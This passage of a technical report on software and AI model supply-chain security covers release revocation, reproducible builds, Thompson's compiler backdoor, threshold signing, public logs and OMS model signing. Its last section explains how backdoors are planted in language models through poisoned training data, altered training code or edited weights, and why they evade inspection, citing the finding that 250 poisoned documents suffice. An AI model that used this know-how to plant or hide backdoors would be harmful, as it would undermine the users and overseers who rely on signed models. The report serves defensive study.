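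The publisher also has to know which earlier version was good. SolarWinds customers who removed the infected 2020 updates might have gone back to the October 2019 version, which already contained the attackers' test changes.

### A vehicle that connects every 30 days

A hypothetical vehicle connects to its maintenance network every 30 days. On day 0 it downloads a malicious release and starts using it. On day 1 the publisher discovers the problem and revokes the release. The vehicle doesn't receive the revocation until day 30, so it runs the malicious release for 30 days, 29 of them after the revocation. If it misses that connection, it keeps running the release until day 60.

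An expiring approval would set a limit. Each time the vehicle connects, it receives a short signed statement that it may use a particular release until a certain date. It checks the date whenever it loads the release and at intervals while it runs. If the approval has run out, it stops using the release. The table shows the effect of different lifetimes, assuming that the vehicle has no other release to fall back on:

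| Lifetime of approval | Exposure if it connects on day 30 | Days out of use before day 30 | Exposure if it next connects on day 60 | Days out of use before day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 30 days | 0 | 60 days | 0 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 23 | 7 days | 53 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 | 30 days | 30 |
| 45 days | 30 days | 0 | 45 days | 15 |

A seven-day approval removes 23 days of exposure, but it also takes the release out of use for those 23 days. Because an offline vehicle has no way to distinguish a good release from a bad one, this would happen every month even without an attack. A 30-day approval causes no downtime if the vehicle connects on time, but it also adds no protection. It helps when the vehicle misses a connection, although a vehicle with a good release would then stop too. A 45-day approval allows for a connection up to 15 days late.

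If a vehicle needs the release to move or to detect danger, disabling the release may be worse than continuing to use it. The owner could let the vehicle switch to a limited mode when the approval expires, or to an older release stored on board. Either fallback would reduce the drawbacks of a short approval, if somebody had tested it.

The expiry check also needs to run in a separate, protected part of the system, because malicious software with full control of the vehicle's computer could ignore the expiry date or turn back the clock. Model weights that consist only of numbers would be less able to interfere with the check, because another program loads them.

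The owner could also send the revocation by a different route. A notice that identifies one release by its hash is tiny compared with the release, so a slow radio link could carry it, or a technician could bring it on a USB stick. If the notice arrived on day 3, the exposure would end that day. If an attacker jammed the radio, the expiry date would still limit the exposure.

If the release was new on day 0, a seven-day waiting period would have prevented the exposure, because the vehicle would not have installed the release that day and would have found it revoked on day 30. OpenAI was introducing a similar rule for software packages when the TanStack malware arrived, and says the two affected computers did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the download. A week's wait would not have helped against SolarWinds, whose backdoor went undiscovered for almost nine months after signing.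 Waiting would also delay urgent security fixes. If a fix came out the day before the vehicle connected, the vehicle would not install it until its next connection 30 days later.

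## Independent rebuilds, several signers and public logs

Revocation and expiry dates limit the damage from a malicious release only after someone has found it. SolarWinds' customers ran the infected Orion updates for months, partly because nobody outside the company could check that the program matched its source code. Independent rebuilds let outsiders make that check. Threshold signing requires several key holders to approve a release, and public logs let anyone see what a publisher's key has signed.

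### How a rebuild exposes tampering

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical file. After the publisher releases its file, other parties, called rebuilders, build the same source on their own machines and publish the hashes of their results. If a rebuilder's hash differs from the publisher's, one build contains something the other does not.

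The source code in SolarWinds' repository was clean. Anyone who rebuilt Orion from it would have produced a version without the backdoor, and its hash would not have matched that of SolarWinds' release. To prevent the mismatch, the attackers would have had to break into every rebuilder's machines and make the same change there. One honest rebuilder is therefore enough to expose such an attack, provided that somebody investigates the mismatch.

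The same comparison would have exposed the TanStack attack. SLSA points out that rebuilders do not share the original project's build environment, so the altered cache would not have reached them. Users who got their packages from a rebuilder instead of npm would have avoided the malware.

Rebuilders need the source code, which is a serious obstacle for commercial software. SolarWinds would have had to give Orion's source to an outside company under contract. Somebody also has to act on the results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds don't benefit users until independent parties rebuild the software and installers warn about mismatches or block them. The paper found very few independent rebuilders.

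### Harmless differences between builds

Two builds of the same source code often produce different files even when nobody has tampered with either. In the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) named timestamps as by far the most common cause in Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages. Many tools write the current time into the files they produce. The second most common cause was build paths, the names of the folders where the builds took place. Files can also differ because a tool lists its inputs in no fixed order or uses random numbers.

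A different timestamp changes the hash just as a backdoor does, so developers have to remove the harmless differences before a mismatch is useful evidence of tampering. They can give the build tools a fixed date, sort the inputs and specify the exact version of each tool. A program called diffoscope unpacks two files and shows where they differ.

Even a small difference in tool versions can change the result of a rebuild. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package whose developers had used version 3.2.3 of a code-generation tool. Because the package did not specify a version, the rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different code.

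### Results from Debian and the package registries

Debian has come close to making all of its packages reproducible. Levsen reported on 9 May 2026 that, in the next version of Debian, rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs and 98.3% of those that run on any type of processor. Contributors had fixed 4,347 bugs to reach those figures. Debian's own build machines record which tools they used for each package, and rebuilders use that record to recreate the build environment.

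The next day, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian had begun to enforce reproducibility. New packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce, and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible, no longer enter the collection from which Debian makes its next version. Levsen says the release team can grant exceptions and that older unreproducible packages may stay for now.

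Registries such as npm and PyPI start from a weaker position because developers build their packages elsewhere and upload the finished files. The registry often has no full account of how they built them. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from four registries automatically, using only publicly available information. They counted a rebuild as a match even if it differed in details that don't affect how the program runs, such as timestamps and documentation. These are their results for packages without build records. The last column is the product of the two before it.

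| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matches as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

The shares for whole registries would be even lower, because the researchers left out packages with no link to a public repository. The most common obstacle was finding the exact source version the developer had used to build the package.

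Build records name the source, but they did little to solve that problem. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages with and without the information in the records, using it changed the share that verified by no more than 3.6 percentage points, and for RubyGems the share fell slightly. Packages with records did verify much more often than those without, but this seems to be because projects that issue records have more orderly builds anyway. Some records also named the wrong version, because the release procedure had changed the source after the job started.

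These results affect how much a user can learn from a mismatch. In Debian, a package that suddenly stops matching stands out. On npm, nearly half of the completed rebuilds failed to match, and few if any of those packages are likely to be malicious. In a sample of 134 mismatched packages, the common causes included files that the automated release procedure had generated or changed. The TanStack attackers also added a file during a release job, so a rebuilder would have had to distinguish their file from many harmless ones.

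One answer is to ignore differences known to be harmless. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,180 popular PyPI releases, according to a summary by Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work. Two existing rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of cases. A program that disregards harmless differences accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source as matches. But attackers could hide code in whatever the comparison ignores. The 3CX attackers hid theirs in the part of a file that the Windows signature check leaves out.

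Reproducibility also decays. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, went back to 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, which makes about 78% overall. Most of the failed builds needed a component that was no longer available. An organisation that wants to check software years later has to keep copies of the tools and components as well as the source. (For an AI model, a rebuild would mean repeating the training run, which is harder.)

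### Thompson's compiler

Matching hashes prove little if every rebuilder uses the same compromised tool. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a backdoor in a compiler:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him.
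2. He added another change, so that whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this altered source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He then removed both changes from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another backdoored compiler. The login program kept its extra password, with "no trace in source anywhere". Two rebuilders who used this compiler would have produced identical backdoored login programs.

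Attackers have targeted development tools, as with the Induc virus and the altered linker at video-game companies. Wheeler's web page on defences against Thompson's attack also describes XcodeGhost, a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools that app developers used in 2015. FireEye estimated that it added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. None of these attacks needed the self-reproducing step in Thompson's, because the attackers did not try to hide the change from someone who rebuilt the tool itself.

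### Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler answered Thompson in a 2005 paper and in his 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. His method, which develops an idea of Henry Spencer's, uses a second compiler to check the first.

Let A be the suspect compiler and s its published source code. Let T be a different compiler that can also compile s. Write c(s, T) for the program that T produces from s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the check has two steps:

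X = c(s, T)

Y = c(s, X)

If A is a faithful translation of s, Y should be identical to A. X will usually differ from A, because T translates source code in its own way. But X and A are both translations of s, so they should behave the same way and produce the same file when they compile s. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it reproduces the backdoor whenever it compiles s. X does not, because T contains no code to insert it, so Y and A differ.

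The check works only if the suspect compiler gives the same output each time it compiles the same source, and T has no backdoor that affects this compilation. T may be slow, old or even malicious in other ways. The defender can choose T after the attack, so an attacker can't know in advance which compilers to subvert.

Wheeler proved the result formally and tried the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler he had deliberately corrupted. Developers of GNU Mes, a compiler meant as a clean starting point for building a whole operating system, later applied the method on three versions of Linux. All three gave identical results, but each used a version of GCC as the second compiler, so Wheeler thinks the test increased confidence only to a limited extent.

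The method shows that a compiler matches its source, so people can review the source instead of the finished program, but they still have to find any malicious code in that source. The method also doesn't rule out tampering with the computer's hardware, and Wheeler considers an equivalent comparison for hardware much harder.

### XZ Utils

In the attack on XZ Utils, a compression program that many versions of Linux use, the malicious code, a backdoor, was in the files that builders took as their source. Freund (2024) reported it on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, after looking into remote logins that used too much processing time.

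Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent about three years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer and eventually published releases. Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that the attacker split the backdoor between two places. The harmful program was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The instructions that unpacked it during a build were only in the release archive, a bundle of source files that Jia Tan made and signed. People who read the repository would not have seen those instructions.

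Many Linux distributions built XZ from the archive. XZ builds reproducibly, so independent parties who used the same archive and environment would have got identical files, all with the backdoor. Nobody had tampered with the build. Levsen makes the general point that software can build reproducibly and still be insecure.

Malka proposes building XZ once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the results. This would have exposed the attack, because the build from the repository would have lacked the backdoor. Comparing the source files directly is less useful, since developers often add generated files to an archive for good reasons. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, calls checking all those differences "hard and boring work for humans".

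Malka's method works only if the attacker kept part of the backdoor out of the repository. Jia Tan could also change the repository, and could have put the unpacking instructions there, at greater risk of discovery. The two builds would then have matched, and only someone who examined the source or noticed what the finished program did could have found the backdoor.

### Requiring several signatures

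Threshold signing divides the power to approve a release among several key holders. The publisher names n key holders, and a device accepts a file only if at least k of them have signed its hash. In a two-of-three scheme, the device holds three public keys and needs valid signatures from at least two of them. (In another version, each key holder has a share of a single key, and any k of them can use their shares to make one ordinary signature.) The Update Framework already allows k-of-n rules for its most important roles.

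Suppose that each of three keys has a 5% chance of theft during a year, and that the thefts are independent. These numbers are invented. With a single key, the chance of a forged approval is 5%. With a two-of-three rule, a thief needs exactly two keys or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is 0.725%, about one-seventh of the risk with one key. Requiring all three signatures would reduce it further, but then one lost key or absent key holder would block every release. If each key also has a 5% chance of being unavailable when the publisher needs it, the choice looks like this:

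| Rule | Chance of a forged approval | Chance that a genuine release has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

The calculation holds only if one theft does not make another more likely. Three keys on the same company network, under the same administrator, would not meet that condition. An additional 1% chance that a single intruder got all three at once would raise the two-of-three risk from 0.725% to about 1.7%.

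Now add a 2% chance that somebody has poisoned the build. All three key holders receive the same file from the same build machine, and they approve it in good faith. With one key, the total risk is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069

With the two-of-three rule it is:

1 − 0.99275 × 0.98 ≈ 0.027

The total risk has fallen only from 6.9% to about 2.7%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the build. Adding more signers would barely help, because the risk would still be 2% even if nobody could steal a key.

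It would help more if the signers stopped sharing a build. Suppose each signer rebuilds the release on a separate machine, which has an independent 2% chance of being poisoned, and signs only if the hashes match. An attacker then has to steal the key or poison the machine of at least two signers, and the risk falls to about 1.4%. A 1% chance that the source itself is malicious, as with XZ, raises the total to about 2.3%.

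Signers therefore need to examine different evidence. One could review the changes to the source, another could rebuild the file, and a third could compare it with the list of planned releases and test how it behaves. Requiring only two of the three signatures would then be a mistake, because the first and third signers could approve a poisoned build that only the second could detect. The publisher should require a signature for each kind of evidence, and appoint a deputy for each signer to avoid delays.

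This takes more effort than handing out extra keys, because each signer needs time, skill and access to the material. Tools for combining several rebuilders' results are at an early stage. The developer kpcyrd announced the first version of one such tool, repro-threshold, on rb-general, the reproducible-builds mailing list. It connects Debian's installer to the rebuilders.

### Public logs of signatures

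A publisher can use a public log to discover that somebody else is using its key. The signing reports that Kim and colleagues proposed would not reveal a thief with a copied key. Devices can close that gap by refusing any signature that lacks proof of an entry in a public log. A thief must then either record the signature where the publisher can see it or leave it off the log and have devices reject the file.

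The log has to be append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. The usual design hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left. The operator signs this root hash and publishes it. A change to any entry would change the root. To prove that a file is among about a million entries, the operator has to send only 20 other hashes, because a million entries take about 20 rounds of pairing. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can also check that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

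A dishonest operator could show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else. People monitoring the log can catch this by comparing the root hashes they have received, but only if at least some of them are honest and in contact with each other. Similar logs could help people compare rebuilders' results, which Levsen lists as future work.

The log costs little to run, but monitoring it takes effort because the publisher has to compare each new entry with a list of what it meant to sign. ASUS would have needed to notice the altered updates among thousands of legitimate files signed with the same certificates. Outsiders can read the log too, but they usually won't know which releases the publisher planned.

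A log also can't expose a release like the infected Orion updates, because SolarWinds meant to publish them. Speed also limits how much a log can help, since the TanStack attackers needed only six minutes. Sigstore's public log already covered signatures on TanStack's build records, but the log entries alone did not stop anyone from installing the packages. An alert could have shortened the attack if somebody had been ready to withdraw the packages at once.

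### The defences against the five attacks

The table assumes that publishers had set up each defence properly and that customers' computers rejected any update without the signatures, build records or log entries that defence requires. The threshold column assumes that the extra key holders kept their keys elsewhere but all received the same file. The rebuild column assumes that rebuilders had access to the publisher's source code and compared files soon after release. "Would stop" means that computers would have refused the malicious file, and "would expose" means that somebody could have noticed it, perhaps after some computers had run it. The Stuxnet entries cover only its signed drivers, since the worm could probably have loaded unsigned ones.

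| Attack | Hardware-held keys | Build records | Independent rebuilds | Threshold signing | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Would stop, if the attackers copied the keys; no help if they used the companies' signing machines | Would stop: neither company built the drivers | Would expose: no source at either company would produce them | Would stop, unless the attackers got a second key from the same company | Would expose: each company could see a driver it had not made |
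| ASUS | Would stop, if the attackers copied the keys; no help if they used an ASUS machine | Would stop: the altered program's hash would match no record | Would expose: a rebuild would lack the added code | Would stop, unless the attackers got a second key | Would expose: the log would list updates ASUS had not planned |
| SolarWinds | No help: the company signed the file itself | No help: the record would name the right source and server | Would expose: clean source would give a clean program | No help: all signers would approve the same infected file | No help: the company expected the entry |
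| 3CX | No help: the attackers controlled the build machines, which also signed | No help, if they altered the app during the build; would stop a finished file submitted for signing | Would expose: a clean build would lack the altered libraries | No help: all signers would receive the altered app | No help, if the signature belonged to a planned release |
| TanStack | No help: the release job could obtain a temporary key | No help: the packages had valid records | Would expose: a clean build would lack the attackers' file | Would stop, if npm had required a maintainer's signature from outside the job | Would expose: the log would show releases nobody had planned |

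## How model weights are signed and what the signature covers

The five attacks all involved ordinary software, but publishers can use most of the same defences for AI models. A model usually arrives as a folder of files, some of them very large, and the weights alone may fill dozens. The folder also contains a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces the model reads, and a configuration file, which describes the model's structure. A publisher who signs only the weights leaves these other files unprotected.

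The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a way to sign the whole folder at once. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable tools on 4 April. The group named the signature format OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in June.

### How OMS signs a folder

1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the release.
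2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the list and signature together in a small separate file.
4. The user's tool checks the signature on the manifest before loading the model.
5. It then hashes the files on disk again. The check passes only if every hash matches the manifest.

The manifest uses in-toto, the same format used for build records. The signature is stored in its own file, so the method works with any type of model file.

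To see what the check catches, suppose a release has three files, each containing a few numbers. A simple stand-in for a real hash function multiplies each number by its position in the file, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 12, 7, 30, 5 | 39 |
| Tokenizer | 3, 18, 9 | 66 |
| Configuration | 4, 2 | 8 |

The publisher signs the list 39, 66, 8. Now somebody changes the third weight from 30 to 31, which changes the hash of the weights file to 42. The result depends on when the change happens:

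| Change | Weights hash in the manifest | Weights hash on the device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 39 | Pass |
| After signing | 39 | 42 | Fail: the hashes differ |
| After signing, with the manifest edited to match | 42 | 42 | Fail: the signature does not fit the edited manifest |
| Before signing | 42 | 42 | Pass |

The device loads the same altered weights in the last case as it would have rejected in the second. (With this toy hash, an attacker could easily find other weights that also give 39. With a real hash function, nobody has a practical way to do that.)

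Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a similar test on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2. The author signed the release, verified the signature, and then deleted the configuration file. The next verification failed, although the weights had not changed.

Anyone can sign a model with their own key, so the user has to specify whose signature the tool should expect. The instructions for Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a trial version of the tool, give this as the reason that checking has "no sensible defaults".

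The checking tool can also fail. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0 of the command-line tool had a bug that made it report success even after a check had failed, so a script that relied on its result could have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient for folders that also hold notes or logs, but it would let an attacker add a file without failing the check, which matters if the program that runs the model loads every file in the folder.

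### Why large models need a manifest

If a publisher instead signs the release as a single archive, correcting a small configuration file means hashing and signing the entire archive again. A user who needs only one component also has to download everything to check that component.

The publisher could also sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that users could then combine files from different releases. If a tokenizer from another release assigned different numbers to pieces of text than the tokenizer used in training, the model would misread its input even though every signature was valid. A signed manifest covers the combination of files as well as each individual file.

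*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that hashing a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. With a manifest, the computer can hash several files at once. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that publishers of extremely large models can list separate hashes for parts of a file.

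The delay also depends on when the computer hashes the files. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed hashing on a cloud server with 140 GB of files, the size of a model with 70 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as they arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, but hashing them afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the server had to read everything from disk again.

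### Which keys OMS accepts

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a publisher can sign with a bare key pair, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a public or private authority, or a temporary key from Sigstore. Version 1.1.0 added support for keys held in hardware devices.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends temporary keys as the default. Kliukovkin notes that checking these signatures requires access to Sigstore's public services, so sites without an internet connection have to use ordinary keys or certificates. An organisation can also run its own Sigstore service. A classified military network would probably need one of these alternatives.

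CoSAI gives SolarWinds as an example of a leaked signing key, which temporary keys would help prevent, but SolarWinds signed the infected updates itself.

### Three kinds of signed claim

CoSAI treats a signature as a way for a named party to make a claim about a model that nobody can alter unnoticed. It distinguishes three kinds:

| Claim | What the signer states | How the statement could be wrong |
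|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has this hash | The signer hashed a model that somebody had already altered |
| Origin | This process made the model from these inputs | The signer left out a dataset, or an intruder changed the data during training |
| Property | The model has a certain quality, such as a test score | The test was poor, or the signer tested a different version |

The signature shows who made the claim, and the user has to decide whether to believe the signer. An integrity claim requires little trust, since the signer only has to compute a hash, but a test score requires much more. A developer has an interest in reporting good results for its own model, so a buyer may prefer a score signed by an independent tester. CoSAI's format allows this by letting other parties add their own signed claims.

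CoSAI suggests that users trust the signer less in future if a claim turns out to be false. That gives companies a reason to be honest if they hope to sell more models, but it is little help to a user who has already relied on the model.

An OMS signature currently lets users check only that a model's files have not changed since they were signed. The OMS developers plan to let publishers include other information, such as training data sources. Until then, users who want signed evidence of a model's origin or test results need separate documents.

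### Signing early and checking late

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends. Otherwise, an insider could alter the weights between training and publication, and the signature would cover the altered version. It also recommends a second signature at publication. If nobody was supposed to change the model between the two signatures, both manifests should list the same hashes. If the developer compressed or adjusted the model, each step needs its own signed record of its input and output.

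NVIDIA signs later than CoSAI advises. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publishing it, after training, optimisation and packaging, so the signature would not reveal a change made during any of those stages.

CoSAI recommends that users check a model right after download and ideally again just before it loads into memory. A file can change between a check and its use. Kliukovkin's design for model servers checks the files once, when a server starts. He acknowledges that another program sharing the same storage could alter them afterwards, and that restarting only the main program does not repeat the check. Attackers can exploit even a short gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports flaws in a model-loading library that checked for unapproved code at one point and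 loaded the code at another.

On Kliukovkin's server, a separate check of the largest model would have added about 20 minutes to each start. A loader could avoid most of that delay by hashing the data as it reads them into memory.

### What a malicious distributor can still do

Most users get models from a distributor, such as a public model hub, that stores other people's files. CoSAI says that signing means the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model is "completely eliminated". This is true of changes to the signed files if the user insists on a signature, already knows which key to accept and runs the check. A distributor still has other options:

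- It can delete the signature. If the user's system loads unsigned models, perhaps with a warning, the altered model will run. Kliukovkin's design therefore refuses to start a model with no signature when enforcement is on.
- It can carry out a rollback attack by supplying an old release, or it can supply a model that the publisher signed for another purpose. Kliukovkin proposes checking the model's name and version as well, but he leaves open how a device should tell whether a release is current.
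- It can replace the key. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking it from NVIDIA's own catalogue service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A user who had saved the genuine certificate earlier would notice.
- It can sign in the publisher's name if it controls the publisher's identity. In an experiment described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's model hub Kaggle vouched for each uploader's identity and signed the model during upload. An intruder with control of that system could have obtained signatures in any uploader's name, though Sigstore's public log would have recorded them.

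Signing on upload also does not stop someone with a stolen uploader's login. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the same weakness in software registries. A registry's signature protects users against a tampered copy on another server, but the registry also signs releases uploaded with a stolen token.

CoSAI's claim is therefore too strong. Signing gives the best protection when the publisher signs the model before giving it to the distributor, with a key that the distributor does not control and that users got from another source.

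### Changes the manifest does not cover

Even if every file matches the manifest, the system may behave differently from the one the publisher tested, because other components affect what a model does:

- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task. The program applies it on top of the signed weights, whose hashes stay the same.
- Compression for a smaller chip produces new weights, which need a new signature.
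- System instructions are text that the operator puts before every request, for example to tell the model which reports to treat as urgent.
- Retrieved data are documents that the system looks up and passes to the model along with a question. Somebody who can edit the documents can influence the answer.
- Sensor software crops, resizes or brightens an image before the model receives it. An update to a camera could make the model miss objects it used to recognise.
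- Runtime code loads the weights and carries out the calculations. Some models also come with their own code, which runs on the user's computer when the model loads.

A publisher can bring an adapter, a fixed set of instructions or the model's own code under the signature by putting them in the release folder. This doesn't work for retrieved documents that change every day, and sensor software usually comes from another supplier with its own signing key. A military that approves a complete configuration would have to keep track of all of these components.

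### Compressed copies of signed models

Compression is a common reason the signed weights are not the ones that run. People who run models on their own computers often use a compressed copy made by a third party. The usual method, quantization, divides the weights into small blocks and replaces each weight with a short code. Multiplying the code by a scale factor shared by the block gives roughly the original weight.

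Checking the original signature can't show whether the compressed copy is faithful, and the third party's signature would only show who made the copy. To test the copy, somebody else could repeat the compression from the signed weights and compare hashes, as with a reproducible build. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether publishers give enough information to do this.

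The researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, on the model hub Hugging Face. Two contained no model files. The other 198 all lacked some of the information the researchers required to repeat the compression exactly. For up to 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and the missing information was about the software and machine used.

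Those details matter because tiny differences in arithmetic can change the result. Dividing a weight of 0.25 by a scale of 0.0999 gives 2.503, which rounds to a code of 3. Dividing it by a scale of 0.1001 gives 2.498, which rounds to 2. Some processors multiply and add in a single step and round once, while others round after each operation, and this difference can be enough to change the scale that the software chooses.

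Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of the collections. Using only the published description, they matched one. When they also supplied the precision used for each part of the model and turned off the combined multiply-and-add step, they matched seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm processor. In a test on one model, turning off that step did not measurably change quality. Recording a few more settings could therefore solve most of the problem.

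Compression software often uses calibration data, which indicate how much each weight matters, and these were harder to recreate. When the researchers recomputed them from the same text, the values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%. That difference changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers, so publishers need to supply the calibration file itself.

Looking for suspiciously large differences is a poor substitute for requiring an exact match. In the researchers' tests, an attacker could make small changes to about 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the variation between honestly made copies. A more carefully targeted change also escaped their test. An exact match does not reveal a backdoor in the original weights, because repeating the compression honestly will reproduce the same file.

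The results cover popular public downloads, many made by people with no connection to the original developer. A developer that compresses its own model can test the compressed version and sign it as a separate release, as CoSAI recommends for every derived model.

### Who signs and checks models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge, but to check a model themselves, users have to install a separate tool, download the signature and run the check.

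IBM also signs models in its Granite family. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and gives users commands to run themselves, as NVIDIA does. An OpenSSF case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have adopted OpenSSF's method, but describes the work there as a prototype.

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many model repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin. When version 1.0 of the signing tools appeared, Sigstore named Hugging Face as a hub that could build them in, but that does not show whether Hugging Face now checks signatures by default.

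Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that model producers had begun signing their models, but that checking the signatures was still a manual step when servers downloaded models to run. The closest existing tool he found, which Red Hat includes in one of its products, checks only the workloads an operator has marked. He proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used system for running models, but its developers had not yet accepted it.

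These accounts deal with commercial and open-source services, so they are not evidence of what defence suppliers do. A military buyer could test a supplier's system by changing one weight in a signed test copy of a model and seeing whether the system still loads it.

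## Harmful behaviour trained into a model before signing

Like SolarWinds' infected updates, a model can already contain a backdoor when its developer signs it. An attacker can put one there in several ways:

- Training data. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the harmful behaviour, which researchers call data poisoning. The model learns the pairing along with everything else.
- Training code. The attacker changes the program that runs the training, so that it alters the data as it reads them or adds examples that are in no stored dataset.
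- Weights. The attacker gets access to the finished model and trains it a little further, or edits the numbers directly, before the developer signs.

Reviewing the stored training data helps only against poisoned data, and the review itself is difficult. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, spent several years studying backdoors in AI models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models it builds on.

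### Weights have no source code to read

Once investigators found the malicious code added to SolarWinds' software, they could read it. Model weights have no readable source code, and neither the trigger for a harmful behaviour nor the behaviour itself can be read from any single weight. Comparing the weights with an earlier version shows that training changed them, but legitimate training changes them too.

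Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware hidden in a model's files from a backdoor in its weights. Ordinary security software can look for the malware, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious program for it to find.

Researchers can find traces of a backdoor inside a model if they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. It broke down the models' internal activity into recurring patterns, some of which separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But it found that these patterns did not necessarily control the change of language, so an investigator could find a reliable sign of the trigger and still not know which part of the model to repair.

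### 250 poisoned documents

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and the largest models in the study were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

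The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that attackers controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For that model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

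A developer therefore can't rely on a huge dataset to dilute the poisoned documents. Spot checks would not help much either. If its documents were of that average length, the largest dataset would contain about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

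Souly and colleagues leave open whether behaviours more complex than producing gibberish would need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text-predicting model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

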